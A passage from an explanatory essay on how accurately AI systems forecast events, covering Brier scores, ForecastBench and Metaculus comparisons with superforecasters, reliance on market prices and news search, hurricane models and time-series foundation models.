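where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of an interest-rate cut. The score is 0.09 if the cut comes and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

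(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

so the best policy is to report the true chance. The second term remains even then. With q = 0.7, a perfect forecaster still expects to score 0.21. A Brier score therefore combines the forecaster's mistakes with chance that nobody could have predicted, and it means little without another forecaster's score for comparison.

### Level with superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with top forecasting records. Half the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

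In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A large p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can also produce one. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

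The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones that AI systems answered in 2026. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, but the institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The benchmark's staff had earlier extended a trend line to predict when AI would match the superforecasters. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds found that the best AI score had improved by 0.015 in a year and was still 0.017 behind the superforecasters' score. They estimated parity in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from January 2026 to November 2027. They also estimated parity in June for dataset questions alone and in August for market questions. AI systems matched the superforecasters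 on dataset questions in May, first ranked above them on market questions at the end of June, and probably reached parity overall in July.

So the assumption of steady progress did well, though only over several months. The overall result also looks earlier than it was because the standard changed. The trend line predicted when the scores would be equal, whereas the July finding was that any difference was too small to detect.

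### How much comes from the market price?

ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether each of 527 entrants did better than the market. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did demonstrably better.

The allowance matters because some entrants will beat the market by luck. Dominus counted 90 entrants whose true advantage could plausibly be zero and calculated that about two of them would pass an ordinary test by chance. The two that passed were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the comparison group from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had named because it scored so well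 on largely the same questions.

Dominus describes this as a test against the price shown in the entrants' prompt, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due. The prompt price was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. An entrant could therefore improve on the prompt price and still fail the test. Even so, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than the prompt price.

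The institute also runs its own models with and without the price. It reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 0.5 gives 50 and perfect forecasts give 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse on average. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Both had the price, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but neither score measures forecasting without it.

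Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, has made similar criticisms. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It adds that the superforecasters answered many questions in little time and without the teamwork that improves their results, that every question has a yes-or-no answer, and that most resolved questions have short horizons. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which the AI system matched but did not beat the market. In its explanation for one forecast, the system reported relying heavily on market-based trackers.

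Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of these points are sound, and the institute concedes the point about the age of the human forecasts. Good Judgment also argues, plausibly, that an AI system anchored to market prices will repeat the market's mistakes, but this doesn't apply to a system that forecasts without seeing prices.

### Training or today's news?

A language model's forecast can use patterns learned in training and news found at the time of forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested the learned patterns alone by giving models only the wording of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On questions that resolved after the end of June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Forecasting every question with the overall share that resolved yes would have scored 0.216. So the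 models had learned something about which events are likely, but not much.

Li and colleagues treat all these questions as later than the models' training data, but according to their own list of cutoff dates, three of the four models could have been trained on some of the outcomes. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has training data that stop in March 2025, and it scored best, so leaked outcomes probably don't explain the result.

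Wang and colleagues measured how much access to news improves models' forecasts. Eight recent models answered 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026, first without tools and then with a news archive and a screened web search. The search excluded prediction-market sites so the models couldn't copy market prices. Without tools, the models scored between 50.3 and 55.0 on the Brier Index, where a score of 50 requires no skill. Every model improved with the tools, by 3.4 points on average.

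Polymarket covered 54 of the questions. Without search, every model did worse than the market price, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With search, six of the eight models were between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it. The events had already happened before the test, so leaks were possible. But the archive alone, which held only pages captured before 1 July, accounted for about four fifths of the overall improvement. The comparison with the market is less certain because it rests on only 54 questions.

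How much a model gained from using tools depended closely on how many pages it read and hardly at all on how well it forecast without them. In the cases that Wang and colleagues traced, models without tools extended a trend, while models with search found a fact that suggested a different outcome, such as a split vote at a central bank. Search couldn't help when the published consensus was wrong, as when every box-office forecast overestimated a film's opening.

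Recent news accounts for much of these systems' success, and what they compressed from past data would not be enough without it. Training still matters, because a model has to work out what the news implies. The weakest of the eight models had access to the same sources but gained only 1.5 points.

### Against professionals on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament called FutureEval that avoids several of Good Judgment's objections. Professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, or bots. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. Some questions require a number or a choice among several options. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half.

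If a yes-or-no question comes out yes, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / professionals' probability of yes)

This is the difference between their log losses, in different units. Ben Wilson (2026) published the latest figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December. The last interval in the table is approximated from the reported p-value.

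| Season | Top-ten bot team against professionals | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18 per cent lower than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means 0.3 per cent lower. The summer p-value was 0.935, so the professionals' lead is no evidence that they were better. But the interval is wide enough that either side could have a real advantage of several points.

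Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that they held five of the top ten places, and a bot was in first place. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. (He has since worked with an AI forecasting company.)

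Metaculus makes an inductive assumption explicit when it tells its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This suits questions that resolve within a few months, and 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved no. It is much less clear what to assume about the distant future. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement shows only that they reason alike, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts for years.

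### Will AI go well beyond people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that chance causes most of the remaining error and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. In terms of the Brier score, where p is the forecast and q is the event's true probability, they claim that people's (p − q)² is already small and the rest of the expected score is q(1 − q), which no forecaster can reduce.

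The results so far fit this prediction. AI systems have caught up with skilled people but not clearly passed them, and the bot team's improvement from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from chance. But the results would also fit if AI were going to pass people, because it would have to match them first. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on much else, expected in July 2026 that a year would give a good indication and two years a decisive answer. If the trend continues, AI will be well ahead by mid-2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that the trend will flatten about where it is now.

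A short calculation suggests that people haven't quite reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b, the average of their forecasts has a Brier score (a − b)²/4 lower than the average of their two scores. So if bots and professionals are equally accurate but disagree, averaging their forecasts will beat both. They do disagree, since the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the spring questions but the bots often won by larger margins. The gain may be small, however. If they typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging would improve the score by only 0.0025, which hardly counts as meaningful outperformance.

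### Questions without a track record

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists types of questions where this success may not carry over.

A conditional question is about the chance of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

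Causal questions are harder to score. As with the delivery company's coupons, a pattern can hold without showing what an intervention would do. For example, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue regardless of who won. We can't rerun the election to check, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This will show whether AI systems can tell causal questions from predictive ones, though only in a world whose rules never change.

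The third type concerns AI itself. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems in mathematics, during the year. A single forecast proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Favouring the status quo may be a poor rule for forecasting a field changing this fast.

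### Forecasting storms

Hurricanes are a better case for learning from past data because the physical laws behind them stay the same. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from past weather and starts each forecast from current conditions. Google DeepMind tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024 and published the results in 2025. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average 140 kilometres closer to the actual position than those of the European weather centre's ensemble, a leading model that works from the laws of physics. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began consulting it in 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, it predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading physics-based models, and it also predicted their strength well.

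This is strong evidence that a system trained on the past can forecast new events, since none of that season's storms existed when the training data ended. Storm forecasting also has advantages that political forecasting lacks. Publishing a forecast doesn't change a storm's course, and the model receives new measurements every day that can correct its forecasts. The warming climate changes the conditions in which storms form, but slowly compared with the five days a forecast covers.

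### Forecasting by copying

AI systems also forecast series of numbers, such as sales or electricity demand. A time-series foundation model is a network trained on many series so that it can continue series that were not in its training data. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that this is hard because the model usually has only one history of the series, and the process behind it may have changed during that time.

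In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) compared six such models with a very simple program that takes the last few values of a series, finds the earlier stretch that most resembles them, and copies whatever came next. Given 2, 5, 9, 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, it can match the final 2, 5 to the first two values and forecast 9, 4, 1, 6. This is the method of analogues that meteorologists used, applied to a single series.

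Zhang and Gilpin tested the forecasters on 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which tiny differences soon grow large. Each forecaster received 512 values and had to predict the next 300. The copying program was more accurate than all six models and used a tiny fraction of the computation. One of the models, Chronos, also often copied earlier stretches, and it did better than the others of its general design. The forecasts of several other models drifted towards the average of the series. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this drift in two of the models to training that minimises squared error. When several futures are possible, their average has the lowest expected squared error, even if the series rarely stays near that value.

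As with the network that predicted orbits, good forecasts here are no evidence that a model has found the underlying law. Copying works because each system's law is fixed and only three to six numbers describe its state. Under the formula for analogues, halving the distance to the best match takes a record about 2^D times as long, where D is the number of dimensions that the system's states fill. The record must be 8 times as long for three dimensions and 1,024 times for ten. Copying also can't produce a value that the series has never had. If a new supermarket cut kettle sales to a new low, the program would keep forecasting the higher sales from before the supermarket opened.

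Newer models can use more than the series they are forecasting. *t0* (2026) describes one that also uses related series and anything known in advance about the future, such as the date of a shop's planned sale. It reports that the best time-series foundation models now beat methods tuned to a particular task on public benchmarks. But leakage affects those benchmarks too. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a review of 401 datasets used to test 22 models, which found that only about 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training data.

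To avoid this, *Foundation or Formula?* tested models on newly simulated series and fixed the procedure before making any forecasts. Of the five foundation models compared, only Google's TimesFM-3 had errors that stayed within bounds on every kind of series tested, and only for forecasts up to two years ahead. Simulation guarantees that no model has seen the data, but researchers still have to choose which kinds of change to simulate.
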